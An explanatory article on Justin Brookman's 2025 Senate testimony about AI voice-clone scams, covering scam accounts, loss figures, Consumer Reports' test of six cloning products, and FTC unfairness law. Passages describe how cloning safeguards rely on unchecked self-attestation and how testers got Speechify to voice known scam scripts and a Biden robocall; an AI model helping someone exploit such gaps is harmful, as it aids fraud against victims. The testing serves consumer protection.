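# Justin Brookman's 2025 Senate testimony on AI voice-clone scams

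## The hearing, the witness and the scams he described

On 21 May 2025 Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at the non-profit Consumer Reports, told a US Senate subcommittee that companies selling AI voice-cloning tools should have to take steps to prevent their use for fraud. He cited Consumer Reports' test of six voice-cloning products, four of which copied a voice without any technical check that its owner had agreed. He argued that existing consumer-protection law may already impose this duty and that Congress could make it explicit in legislation.

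Voice cloning uses AI to copy a person's voice from a short recording. The user can then make the copy say anything. This helps criminals run imposter scams, in which they pretend to be someone the victim trusts, such as a relative, an official or a company.

### The witness and the hearing

Consumer Reports, founded in 1936, tests and rates products, campaigns for consumer laws and has about six million members. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, his written statement for the hearing, Brookman (2025) said he had led its technology policy for seven years. Before that he worked in civil law enforcement. The hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), lists him as a former policy director of the technology research and investigation office at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. Earlier he was chief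 of the Internet Bureau in the New York Attorney General's office. He told the senators that his FTC office had about five people and that the agency could not do a fraction of what it wanted to. When they asked him what agencies needed to fight cloning scams, his first answer was more staff for the FTC.

The hearing's full title was "The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly: AI-Generated Deepfakes in 2025". It took place before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was in the chair, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was the ranking member, meaning the senior member from the minority party. Four other witnesses spoke:

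- Martina McBride, a country singer from Nashville, for herself and other artists
- Mitch Glazier, chief executive of the Recording Industry Association of America, for the record labels
- Christen Price, senior legal counsel at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which represents survivors of sexual exploitation in court
- Suzana Carlos, head of music policy at YouTube

The other four witnesses endorsed the NO FAKES Act, Blackburn and Klobuchar's bill on unauthorised computer-made copies of people's voices and likenesses, while Brookman supported it only with amendments. He was the only witness whose main subject was fraud against ordinary consumers, and that subject received limited time. Klobuchar, who introduced him as "the non-Grammy winner", asked the only two questions he answered in the 78-minute hearing.

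On Monday 19 May, two days before the hearing, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Klobuchar had written with Senator Ted Cruz. The law makes it a crime to post real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. It does not cover phone scams that use a cloned voice to ask for money, but several speakers treated it as proof that Congress could act on deepfakes and as a model for the next bill.

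### How the scam runs

Klobuchar said that cloning a voice takes only a few seconds of audio, and a video on social media will often supply that. The user gives the product the clip, the product builds a model of the voice, and the user chooses what it says. Newer software also works live, so that a listener hears the caller's words in someone else's voice. Brookman also described legitimate uses, including audio editing, film dubbing and narration. Blackburn mentioned that AI had helped the country singer Randy Travis share his music again.

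The "grandparent scam" is older than AI voice cloning. A caller tells someone, often an older person, that a relative has had an accident or is in jail and needs money at once. Callers used to be able to attempt only a rough imitation of a young relative, and relied on the victim being too alarmed to notice. A cloned voice improves the imitation, which was the weakest part of the deception. The scam still uses urgency, a request for secrecy, and personal details that make the story plausible.

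One Consumer Reports member in New York described a call from a frightened "grandson" who said he had crashed his car at college, needed $5,000 and did not want his parents to know. When the member went to the bank, a teller warned that it was a scam, but the member was sure of the voice and did not believe her. In another account, a Minnesota parent heard what sounded like their daughter crying and not making sense before a supposed officer took over the call. The parent checked a location-sharing app and saw that the daughter was at home.

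In several of these accounts, people became suspicious for reasons other than the sound of the voice. A Minnesota grandfather reasoned that he would have heard about real trouble from the caller's mother. A New York grandmother said the voice was exactly Mac's, but she noticed that the caller had used the wrong name for her and that Mac had no reason to be in New Jersey. These accounts give some support to Brookman's advice to Klobuchar at the hearing that families agree on a secret word a scammer could not find out.

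### Evidence that the calls happen

Brookman included seven such accounts. Consumer Reports collected them through a February 2024 request asking people across the country whether a scammer had phoned them while imitating someone they knew or someone famous. People with a story to tell are the most likely to answer such a request, and Brookman did not say how many replied. The accounts therefore show that convincing calls of this kind happen, but they cannot be used to estimate how common the calls are.

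The accounts also don't establish how the voices were made. None of the seven members had a recording that an analyst had examined, a confession, or any trace of the software. They had only the memory of a voice, usually one in distress. The crying daughter is the hardest case to judge, because sobbing hides much of what makes a voice recognisable and a human actor could have produced it. The Indiana member's account more strongly suggests cloning, because the relative had an unusual voice and the caller put "him" on the line only after the member had voiced suspicion. This is still an inference, but victims can seldom offer better evidence because the call leaves nothing to test once it ends.

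Brookman cited *Washington Post* reports about people who had sent thousands of dollars after hearing what they thought was a family member's voice, and about the managing director of a British energy company who wired $240,000 to Hungary because he believed his boss had asked him to. Klobuchar said her state director's husband had received a call in the voice of a son serving in the Marines. The family realized the call was fake because the son could not have phoned from where he was deployed. She also mentioned an FBI alert from the previous week about criminals cloning the voices of officials.

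The firmest evidence in the written statement concerns election interference. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary election, a political consultant and a magician used the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs to copy President Biden's voice, and sent voters a recorded message discouraging them from voting. Investigators knew who had made the recording and with which product. It is the only voice-cloning case in the statement where Brookman could name the tool. He could not link any victim of the family-emergency calls to any company, which is a gap in an argument about what companies should have to do, though it may have been unavoidable.

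Brookman cited a 2021 study by Nils Köbis and colleagues, which found that people struggle to recognise deepfake videos and overrate their ability to do so. It does not directly show whether people can recognise a cloned voice on a telephone call, where there is no picture to check. Brookman wrote that these services produce content "indistinguishable from authentic content", but he was more measured at the hearing, where he told Klobuchar that a deepfake voice is "usually good for a little while" and getting better.

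### How much money is involved

Most of the figures in circulation cover far more than voice cloning. The FTC (2026) recorded $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 level. Almost one fraud report in three was about an imposter. The agency published no separate figure for AI or for family-emergency calls, and most of the detail it did publish concerns other kinds of imposter scam. Some of the costliest cases began with a fake security alert, often in the name of a bank. Reports of government imposters rose by 40%, which a consumer alert from the FTC (2026) attributed partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls.

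The FBI came closer to a direct measure. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime, gave AI its own section for the first time in its annual report for 2025. The centre received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. The bureau also had a category for "distress scams", in which criminals use cloned voices to fake a relative's emergency. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) and PPC Land both put losses in that category at a little over $5 million.

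| Reported US losses in 2025 | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All fraud, FTC | about $16 billion | FTC |
| Imposter scams, FTC | $3.5 billion | FTC |
| Business impersonators, FTC | nearly $1 billion | FTC |
| Government impersonators, FTC | about $920 million | FTC |
| All internet crime, FBI | $20.9 billion | PPC Land |
| Complaints referring to AI, FBI | $893 million | PPC Land |
| AI-linked investment fraud, FBI | $632 million | iTnews |
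| Distress scams with cloned voices, FBI | more than $5 million | SecureWorld |

The two agencies keep separate databases, so their figures shouldn't be added together or divided by one another. In the FBI's figures, the scam that Brookman described at greatest length accounts for less than 1% of the losses that victims linked to AI.

The $5 million figure is probably too low, though nobody has measured the error. Victims under-report fraud of every kind, and this count misses those who never suspected a clone and so didn't mention AI. The FBI itself has cautioned that its AI totals may be understated. Scammers also use cloned voices outside the distress category. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists them among the tools the bureau described, alongside fake profiles, forged identity documents and videos of public figures, so some of the investment losses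 may involve them. That would fit Brookman's account of fake celebrity endorsements, in which he cited a man who reportedly lost $690,000 after watching a fake Elon Musk recommend an investment. Some victims may also inflate the count by wrongly assuming that a voice was AI.

In July 2026, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, gave the Senate an estimate that corrected for under-reporting. He put the true cost of scams at between 7 and 25 times the reported sum (*The AI Deception Machine*, Winters, 2026). At the top of that range, distress scams would cost about $125 million a year, which is serious but still a small part of all fraud. The multiplier is crude because Winters derived it for scams in general.

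Winters also used the broad totals to argue that AI has accelerated losses. He listed impersonation among the kinds of scam "very easily carried out by AI" and gave the FTC's figure of $3.5 billion for the whole category, in which he included government imposters and fake delivery and toll texts as well as grandparent scams. That figure does not separate scams that used AI from those that did not. He wrote that losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI reached the market, which he dated to the end of 2023. In the FBI totals he gave, however, reported losses rose by 97% from 2019 to 2021, by 81% from 2021 to 2023 and by 67% from 2023 to 2025. The increase in dollars was larger each time, but the rate of growth fell, so although AI may well have made matters worse, these totals cannot show that it did.

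Older people bore $352 million of the $893 million in AI-linked losses, according to AARP (2026), the American association for older people. These figures leave out harm that isn't financial. The Minnesota parent who heard a crying daughter lost no money but was shaken "for a long time".

### What Brookman had said six months earlier

This was Brookman's second Senate appearance on AI fraud in six months. On 19 November 2024 he had testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's transcript, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), lists John Hickenlooper of Colorado as chair and Blackburn as ranking member, so she had heard much of the case before.

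She had already heard much of the wording. Brookman (2024), in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, used the same seven accounts, the same press cases and nearly the same legal argument. He updated the text unevenly for May 2025. The later version correctly places a California law in September "of last year", but it dates an FTC enforcement sweep of September 2024 to "September of this year" and still calls Donald Trump the president-elect. These slips don't damage the argument, but they show how old some of the material was. The members' accounts were fifteen months old by the time of the hearing, in a field that Brookman himself described as improving rapidly.

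Compared with the earlier text, the May testimony had four substantial new parts: the cloning study, which Consumer Reports had published in March 2025; comments on the NO FAKES Act; a section on protecting whistleblowers; and opposition to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had just put into its budget bill. Brookman also added the New Hampshire case and the passage on live voice-swapping.

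Brookman's May statement also omits statistics from two sources he had cited in November. The first was FTC data for 2023, when people reported 853,935 imposter scams. About a fifth of those reports involved a loss of money, totaling $2.7 billion. The second was a national survey by Consumer Reports, in which nearly 9% of respondents had lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam. The May statement contains no total for imposter-scam losses. At the hearing, he told Klobuchar that the numbers were "going up dramatically" but did not specify which numbers he meant.

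Brookman had reached his conclusion about voice-cloning companies before Consumer Reports published its test of them. In November he classed "voice impersonation companies" among the AI businesses whose products would probably serve mainly for harm, and concluded that they should carry heavier obligations. In May he repeated the sentence but changed the phrase to "the voice impersonation companies we assessed". His earlier evidence included a 2024 report by the news outlet Proof on how easily people could clone a voice without consent.

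## Consumer Reports' test of six voice-cloning products

Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, wrote the voice-cloning study that Brookman brought to the May hearing. The organisation published it on 10 March 2025. Its announcement of the study, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, lists the companies as Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify.

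Brookman told the senators that Consumer Reports had picked companies that offered free or cheap tools and differed in how they guarded against misuse. For each product, researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from publicly available audio. They also recorded what each company asked of new customers.

Consumer Reports counted technical mechanisms as safeguards if they confirmed the speaker's consent or limited users to cloning their own voices. It did not count self-attestation, in which users tick a box to say they have the right to clone a voice, because nobody checks the statement.

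The researchers also read the companies' privacy policies and asked them about data use, security and unauthorised clones, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, which summarises the full report. Some companies reserved the right to share customers' voice recordings or train their AI on them. Some described practices that protected customers better than their written policies did. Not every company replied, and Consumer Reports had to rely on the others' own accounts.

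### Results

The researchers easily cloned a voice with four of the six products. Descript and Resemble AI made misuse harder by requiring the customer to speak a specific phrase first. Both checks were imperfect, though Descript's was stronger. The prices below come from NBC Miami, which carried an NBC News story on the study. The rest of the information comes from Brookman's statement.

| Product | Consent check | Information needed to open an account and make a clone | Price of a custom clone, March 2025 |
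|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | None, only self-attestation | More than a name and email address | $5 |
| Speechify | None, only self-attestation | Name, email address or both | Free |
| PlayHT | None, only self-attestation | Name, email address or both | Free |
| Lovo | None, only self-attestation | Name, email address or both | Free |
| Descript | Spoken phrase | Name, email address or both | Free |
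| Resemble AI | Spoken phrase | More than a name and email address | $1 |

Brookman uses "four of the six" for two different groups of companies. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo had no consent check. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked customers for no more than a name, an email address or both. Only Resemble AI both had a consent check and asked for more information. Brookman did not specify what else Resemble AI and ElevenLabs asked for, but it was presumably payment details, since they were the two companies that charged for a clone.

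Press reports gave other totals. NBC News counted five products with easily bypassed safeguards because it included Resemble AI, while eWeek credited both Resemble AI and Descript with meaningful protection. Consumer Reports' own figure of four is safer to quote because it covers the products with no technical consent check, so it doesn't depend on a judgement about how good a check has to be.

The prices matter for Brookman's argument because they show that a company can ask for some proof of consent and still offer a free or cheap product. Descript ran its check on a free product, and Resemble AI ran its check on one that cost a dollar. Gedye made a similar point when she told reporters that there were "basic steps companies can take" and that some were not taking them. Two examples are enough to show that such steps are possible, so that conclusion is better supported than any claim about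 how common the problem is.

### What the test can and cannot show

Consumer Reports chose the six products partly because their safeguards differed, so the proportion that failed may not match the proportion across the market. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, read the result more broadly. In April 2026 she wrote to four voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports had found no technical mechanism in "most of the leading AI voice cloning products". The letters were published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), on which she is the senior Democrat.

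She may well be right about the market, but a test of six products is too small to show it. Proof's 2024 test of eight popular platforms gives her some support. The outlet concluded that most of the companies made little or no attempt to confirm consent. Both samples are small and may include some of the same products.

Brookman described the audio from such tools as realistic, but he reported no experiment in which listeners tried to tell the clone from the employee's real voice. Hassan cited a 2025 paper that partly fills this gap, in which Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid concluded that people are "poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones". It is more relevant to telephone scams than the study of deepfake videos that Brookman had cited.

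The test does not show how many scams involve these six products. NBC News noted that little research existed on the use of AI in phone scams generally. Even a conviction may not establish which tool a criminal used. Hassan described a New York man who went to prison for taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims said they had heard an AI imitation of a relative, but Hassan's letters do not identify the product.

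The researchers also did not measure whether consent checks reduce fraud. That would require comparing misuse before and after a company introduced a check, or between companies with and without one, and the companies hold most of the necessary records. Hassan asked each company how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, and how many of those it had caught before and after the clone was created, but even complete answers would omit undetected attempts.

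### The recommendations and the companies' replies

Consumer Reports gave companies seven recommendations for preventing misuse. According to Hassan's letters, it considered two of them, consent checks and better identification of customers, the "bare minimum".

Consumer Reports suggested that companies require audio of the speaker reading a unique script. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes one such design. A language model writes two new sentences for each session. One states that the speaker agrees to the cloning, and the other adds a variety of speech sounds. The speaker reads both aloud, and the system builds the clone from that recording. Someone who has only an old video of the speaker wouldn't have a recording of those sentences. This requirement would have stopped the researchers from cloning the employee's voice from public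 audio, provided that the system verified the recording.

Companies should collect credit card information along with names and email addresses. This would give investigators a better chance of finding the customer behind fraudulent audio, though it would not prevent the cloning itself. It might also deter people who don't want their names attached to what they make.

Consumer Reports wanted each company to watermark its AI-generated audio with a hidden signal that software can recognise later, and to offer a tool that tells people whether a clip came from its products. A bank or police force with a recording could then identify the company, and the company could look up the account. This doesn't work when nobody recorded the call, as with the seven members whose stories Brookman told. It is more useful against fake celebrity endorsements and mass robocalls, because copies of those remain.

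Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* reported that ElevenLabs, in its reply to the study, said it was adding cryptographically signed information about origin to its audio files under an industry standard called C2PA. This helps a person who has the original file, but someone listening on the telephone receives only the sound. ElevenLabs had also supplied synthetic speech to Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, which said it gained more than 295 hours of training data.

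Consumer Reports recommended that companies detect and prevent unauthorised clones of celebrities and politicians. ElevenLabs replied that it already did so with a system called No-Go Voice, which covers hundreds of public figures. That addresses fake endorsements and political messages, but not scams that clone the voice of an ordinary person, such as the victim's grandson. When the study tested cloning an ordinary person's voice, ElevenLabs required only self-attestation.

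ElevenLabs also listed customer screening and a "voice CAPTCHA", a spoken verification test. The researchers did not have to pass one to make their clone, so the company may have used it only for some services or customers.

Consumer Reports has not always credited ElevenLabs with blocking clones of public figures. In its *Testimony on Pennsylvania Informational Hearing on Scams* (2026), it told state legislators that the companies relying on self-attestation had also failed to prevent clones of celebrities and politicians. That conflicts with ElevenLabs' reply, and Brookman's account of the test doesn't resolve the conflict because it mentions only the employee's voice.

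Consumer Reports used the term "semantic guardrails" for filters that would recognise wording typical of fraud, or other harmful content such as sexual material, and refuse to voice it. Such a filter would have to allow a novelist's dialogue or a bank's training material on fraud, which may contain the same phrases. It is also easier to apply to a typed script than to software that converts a caller's speech live, because the company then has no finished text to inspect before the victim hears the words.

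The most restrictive proposal was that companies consider supervising the cloning themselves instead of selling a tool that customers use on their own. They might also limit who can use the finished voice model and agree by contract who is liable for its misuse. Supervision would take staff time and remove much of the speed and low price that attract legitimate users. Even so, Biometric Update noted in 2025 that Microsoft and OpenAI had held their voice-cloning tools back from wider release because they feared misuse.

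Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "implemented robust safeguards" against deepfakes and voice impersonation. Neither its statement nor the reported parts of ElevenLabs' reply included figures on how often the companies' safeguards worked.

Gradient Flow also lists recommendations that companies keep as little customer data as possible, avoid reusing customers' voice models, and train only on voices whose owners have agreed. These would protect customers more than the people scammers call.

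### Could scammers simply use open-source software?

A criminal who faces a consent check can instead run an open-source voice-cloning program independently, with no company asking for a script or a credit card. Researchers at the security firm NCC Group, whom Hassan quoted, reported in September 2025 that real-time cloning tools were accessible to people "with even limited technical and financial means". If so, rules for commercial products might inconvenience podcasters without stopping organised gangs.

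Much of this does not contradict Gedye's public claims, which were modest. She said that companies could make it "a bit harder" to clone a voice without consent, and she argued in her report that imperfect safeguards are better than none. A small obstacle is worth having if many offenders use whatever tool is easiest. The political consultant and the magician behind the fake Biden call fit that description, since they used a commercial product. Professional fraud groups have more reason and more time to learn another tool.

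Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what share of scammers use each kind of software, so the size of the benefit is unknown. There could also be a drawback, since scammers who moved to open-source programs would leave no customer account and could use software without a watermark. Still, this is a weak reason for a company to keep offering the easiest way to clone a voice. The objection is much stronger against the idea that safeguards at a handful of companies will end voice-cloning scams.

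### The companies after March 2025

In April 2026, Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo and Speechify, and to VEED, which Consumer Reports had not tested. Her questions closely followed the recommendations and covered consent checks, scam phrases, watermarks, detection tools, public figures and contracts on liability. She did not write to PlayHT, Descript or Resemble AI.

ElevenLabs responded publicly that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on cloning public figures and automated and human review for breaches of its rules. The part of its statement quoted in Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) does not mention a new consent check for private people. Lovo, Speechify and VEED did not immediately reply to Axios' request for comment. Axios added that nobody had accused the four companies of wrongdoing.

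By the summer of 2026, Speechify had added a step to its cloning process that showed users a script to read aloud. Law students from the University of California, Los Angeles described the change in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July and addressed to state attorneys general and the FTC. The testers found no effective verification behind the prompt, and the final safeguard was still a box for users to tick.

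The testers created free and paid Speechify accounts and cloned the voices of one private person and one public figure who had not licensed their voice to the company. They also tested the filters, which the test Brookman had described did not do. They entered scripts from known scams, including a false delivery fee, a boss who wanted gift cards, a tax demand and a grandchild who needed bail. Speechify's ready-made voices and the clones spoke all of them. The testers also made a clone of Joe Biden's voice repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall.

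NBC News had listed Speechify's cloning as free in 2025, but the federation later found it on a plan advertised at $19 a month and said the company charged customers for a full year at once. Opening an account still took only an email address, so the federation argued that criminals could work without leaving any digital trail to a real person. This argument is hard to reconcile with the federation's description of cloning as a paid feature, since a payment normally leaves some record. However, the federation also alleged that users could get around some of the payment restrictions.

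The federation is an advocacy group, and it wrote the document to persuade enforcers that Speechify had broken consumer-protection law. The testers examined only Speechify and presented only their own side. But they described their method and published screenshots and the Biden recording, so Speechify or a regulator can easily check the main findings.

If those findings are right, checking a product's screens is not enough to measure progress. A reviewer who looked only at Speechify's screens in 2026 would have recorded an improvement on 2025, because the script prompt made the product appear to have adopted the first of Consumer Reports' recommendations. A law that only required companies to display a consent step would have the same weakness.

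## Does existing law already require tool makers to prevent fraud?

Brookman thought the FTC might not need a new law to make voice-cloning companies guard against fraud. It could "potentially" use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and states could use their own similar laws. But seven months after the hearing, the FTC withdrew its order in the one AI case he had cited as a precedent.

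### The unfairness test

Section 5 contains two bans. A deceptive practice misleads consumers about something that matters to them. Brookman relied mainly on the ban on unfair practices, which can apply even if the company has misled nobody. A practice is unfair if it meets all three parts of a test in the statute:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
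- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Brookman argued that the FTC has long treated a company's failure to deal with harmful uses of its product as potentially unfair. Because fraud is a foreseeable use of voice cloning, a cloning company that takes no reasonable precautions may break the law, even though someone else commits the fraud.

The duty Brookman described covers only cost-effective precautions, meaning those that cost less than the harm they prevent. He did not argue for strict liability, which would make a company answer for every fraud however careful it had been. Suppose a consent check would cost a company $100,000 a year, including lost business from customers who gave up, and the average successful scam took $5,000. The company should adopt the check if it would stop more than 20 scams a year. Brookman added that companies should do more when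 the potential harm is severe or the product's design makes misuse likely.

### The cases behind the argument

Brookman counted nearly a hundred cases since 2005 in which the FTC accused companies of failing to protect consumers' personal information from attack. One involved Verkada, a security-camera company that allegedly failed to keep intruders out of its customers' video feeds. These cases support the principle that a company can be responsible for a crime it should have prevented. But Verkada's attackers broke into its system, whereas a scammer uses a voice-cloning product as an ordinary customer. The two earliest cases he cited, against the retailers BJ's Wholesale Club and DSW, ended in settlements, so neither tested the principle in court.

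Qchex is a closer match. From 2000 to 2006, this website let customers create cheques and send them by email or post. Customers registered with a name, an email address and bank details. For most of that time Qchex did nothing to confirm that the bank account was theirs, so fraudsters could use details copied from anyone's cheque. Qchex eventually froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 cheques totalling more than $402 million, over half the value of all cheques drawn through the service.

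Qchex argued that its users had created the cheques. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that defence in *Federal Trade Commission v. Neovi, Inc* (2010). Judge M. Margaret McKeown reasoned that Qchex had built and controlled the system and was liable for its own conduct in creating and delivering unverified cheques. The FTC didn't have to prove that the company actually knew of the harm, because the injury was a "predictable consequence" of its conduct.

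Qchex also argued that thieves already had the victims' bank details and could have harmed them anyway. McKeown replied that this was no defence. By the same reasoning, a cloning company could not escape liability just because scammers can use open-source software instead. The availability of that software would still affect how much harm a consent check prevents.

In 2005 Qchex began verifying customers' bank accounts by depositing a few cents and asking the customer to report the amount. But it verified only one account per user and did not use the test for emailed cheques at all. The court called this a step in the right direction but ineffective. A court would probably give Speechify little more credit for its unverified script prompt.

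The evidence against Qchex was much stronger than anything now public about a voice-cloning company. Thousands of people had phoned to complain, and Qchex's president testified that the company had expected fraud from the beginning.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, agreed that Qchex deserved to lose but disliked the court's reasoning. In *FTC Busts Check-Issuing Website for Unfair Practices* (2010), he pointed out that without PayPal there would be no PayPal fraud, so the same view of causation could cover many online services. This is a good objection to relying on causation alone, but the rest of the unfairness test gives a service like PayPal some protection, since it can point to its large benefits and its precautions.

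The AI precedent was the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing assistant with 43 functions, including one that drafted customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that this function had little or no legitimate use. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. The commissioners voted 3–2 to bring the case, according to the National Law Review, and Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer a review-writing service. Consumer Reports supported the settlement, and Brookman put Rytr in the same high-risk class as the voice-cloning companies.

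### Applying the test to a cloning service and a chatbot

A service might clone any voice once the customer ticks a box. A scammer could then use it to imitate a woman's grandson and get her to send $5,000.

A loss of that size, repeated across many victims, is a substantial injury. The company generated the false audio, much as Qchex generated the false cheques. But the FTC would need evidence that this particular service caused or was likely to cause such losses, and the accounts in Brookman's statement do not provide that evidence.

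The grandmother is not the company's customer, and neither she nor her grandson can make it check for consent. As McKeown explained, courts ask whether consumers had a free and informed choice. The cloned voice is meant to keep the grandmother from knowing who is calling, which weakens any argument by the company that she could have hung up and phoned her grandson.

The FTC would then weigh the benefits. Descript and Resemble AI showed that a consent check need not remove most of the product's value, but it would burden some honest users. Someone who has lost the ability to speak can't read a new script aloud and would need another way to prove consent.

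Brookman thought ChatGPT was a harder case because of this last part of the test. People ask it for almost anything, so OpenAI would have to anticipate many more kinds of abuse, and restrictions could block useful answers as well as harmful ones. OpenAI had also assessed some risks, including unauthorised voice generation, and limited what the product would do. He still saw a strong case for tougher measures against obvious abuses. For example, ChatGPT had readily written ten reviews of a Washington restaurant when a prompt openly asked for fake ones.

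### Are the legitimate uses really limited?

Brookman wrote that there were "limited positive use cases" for the voice-cloning products and the Rytr review tool, though earlier in the same statement he had said voice-cloning products had "many legitimate uses". At the hearing he went further and gave voice impersonation as an example of a tool that "can be used only for harm".

These descriptions can't all fit the six products Consumer Reports tested. Even the Consumer Federation of America, which accuses Speechify of breaking the law, says Speechify's founder started the company to help with his own dyslexia. Brookman gave no figures on how many customers use cloning for fraud, so he did not establish that the products are "predominantly used for harm".

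His argument is stronger without that claim. He objected to selling voice cloning without reasonable safeguards, so the FTC should count only the benefits that would be lost if a company added those safeguards. Dubbing and narration could continue with a consent check, and the main losses would be some speed and convenience. Similarly, the court in the Qchex case barred the operators from running a similar business without specified consumer protections, rather than banning online cheques.

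### Why the FTC withdrew its Rytr order

The FTC announced on 22 December 2025 that it had set aside the Rytr order, according to Mondaq's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*. The agency's only two commissioners, Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, both voted to set it aside. Ferguson had voted against the original case before he became chairman. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* described this as the first FTC action to carry out the plan. Rytr agreed to the change, so no opposing party defended the original order.

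The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejected the unfairness claim against Rytr on two grounds. First, the agency's original complaint had not shown that Rytr caused or was likely to cause injury, since it did not allege that anyone had posted a review written with the tool. Second, the complaint had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence, even though it described the tool as a quick way to draft a review. The FTC added that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses".

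Much of this came from another commissioner's dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). Holyoak argued that an honest customer might use a draft as a starting point and correct it before posting. She also objected to the FTC using settlements to advance theories that courts would probably reject. That criticism applies to some of the data-security cases too, but not to Qchex, which the FTC won in court.

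The FTC had also accused Rytr under the theory of means and instrumentalities, which makes a company liable for giving others the tools with which they deceive consumers. In setting the order aside, the FTC recognised at least three situations where the theory may apply:

- The company supplies deceptive marketing material, which sellers then use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
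- The company knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

It found that Rytr fit none of them. According to Rytr's records, some customers had generated thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that the company knew or should have known of any illegal use.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, had warned that the original theory would also make the manufacturers of pencils, paper and word processors liable. He compared Rytr with the Betamax video recorder, whose maker was not liable for copyright infringement because the recorder had substantial lawful uses. He accepted that a seller could be liable if it had "reason to know" of a customer's illegal purpose, but concluded more strictly that the government must show the defendant "knew". The 2025 order uses the broader "reason to know" standard,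 which makes a case against a voice-cloning company easier to bring.

### Which precedents survive

The Rytr case no longer supports Brookman's argument. It was already a risky precedent in May 2025, because Ferguson, who had publicly dissented in the case, was FTC chairman. The data-security cases and Qchex still stand. The FTC cannot overrule an appeals court, and its Rytr order does not mention the Qchex decision.

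Brookman also cited a 2016 appeals ruling against the operator of a marketing network whose affiliates made false claims for LeanSpa, a weight-loss supplement. Ferguson cited the same ruling to support the opposite view, because the operator knew about the deception and either took part in it or had authority to control it. The ruling is therefore weak support for a duty on companies that know less about their customers.

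| | Qchex | Rytr | Cloning service using self-attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the product makes | Cheques | Draft reviews | Speech in a real person's voice |
| Evidence of harmful use | More than 13,750 accounts frozen for fraud | No review shown to have been posted | Biden robocall made with ElevenLabs; no family-emergency call traced to a company |
| What the company knew | Thousands of complaints; it expected fraud | Some customers generated huge numbers of drafts | Published warnings; internal complaint records not public |
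| Legitimate use | Paying people | Drafting an honest review | Editing, dubbing and narration |

A cloning service is in one way easier to challenge than Rytr, because a clone made without consent already imitates a real person, whereas a Rytr customer could turn a draft into an honest review. The Biden robocall also shows that someone has used audio from at least one such service to mislead the public. But voice cloning has more obvious legitimate uses than a tool for generating unlimited reviews, so the FTC would be unlikely to call it inherently deceptive.

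Knowledge is harder to prove, because the FTC asks whether a company had reason to know what the person it supplied would do, and a general warning about scams may not be enough. A company that monitored its customers might find an account producing dozens of pleas for bail money and so have that knowledge, but a company that never checked could claim ignorance. In the Qchex decision, McKeown refused to protect a website operator that "turned a blind eye" to fraud. Unfairness is therefore the more promising theory for Brookman, at least in courts that follow that decision.

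The current FTC may not want to bring such a case. *No More Rytr's Block*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, concludes that the agency now appears largely to reject holding providers of neutral tools liable for what their customers do. State attorneys general can still sue under their own consumer-protection laws. State courts often look to federal decisions when interpreting these laws, so the Qchex decision could help the attorneys general too.

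### Staff, penalties and refunds

Even if the FTC wanted to act, it would have limited resources. Brookman reported that it had 1,221 full-time-equivalent staff in May 2025, down 30% from 1,746 in 1979. The economy nearly tripled over that period. These employees handle both competition and consumer protection. The agency had lost nearly 100 employees in the preceding months, and Ferguson had just told a House subcommittee that he expected further reductions through early retirement, voluntary departures and possibly layoffs.

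The FTC cannot impose a financial penalty for most first violations of Section 5. Getting consumers' money back has also been harder since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency's power to seek injunctions in federal court does not let it recover money. The FTC can still pursue refunds through a slower administrative route, or when a company breaks a specific FTC rule.

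In the Qchex case, the court restricted the operators' future business and made them give up $535,358 in revenue. If the FTC won the same kind of case against a voice-cloning company today, it might get only an order to change the product. A company could therefore lose little by waiting until it is sued to add a consent check.

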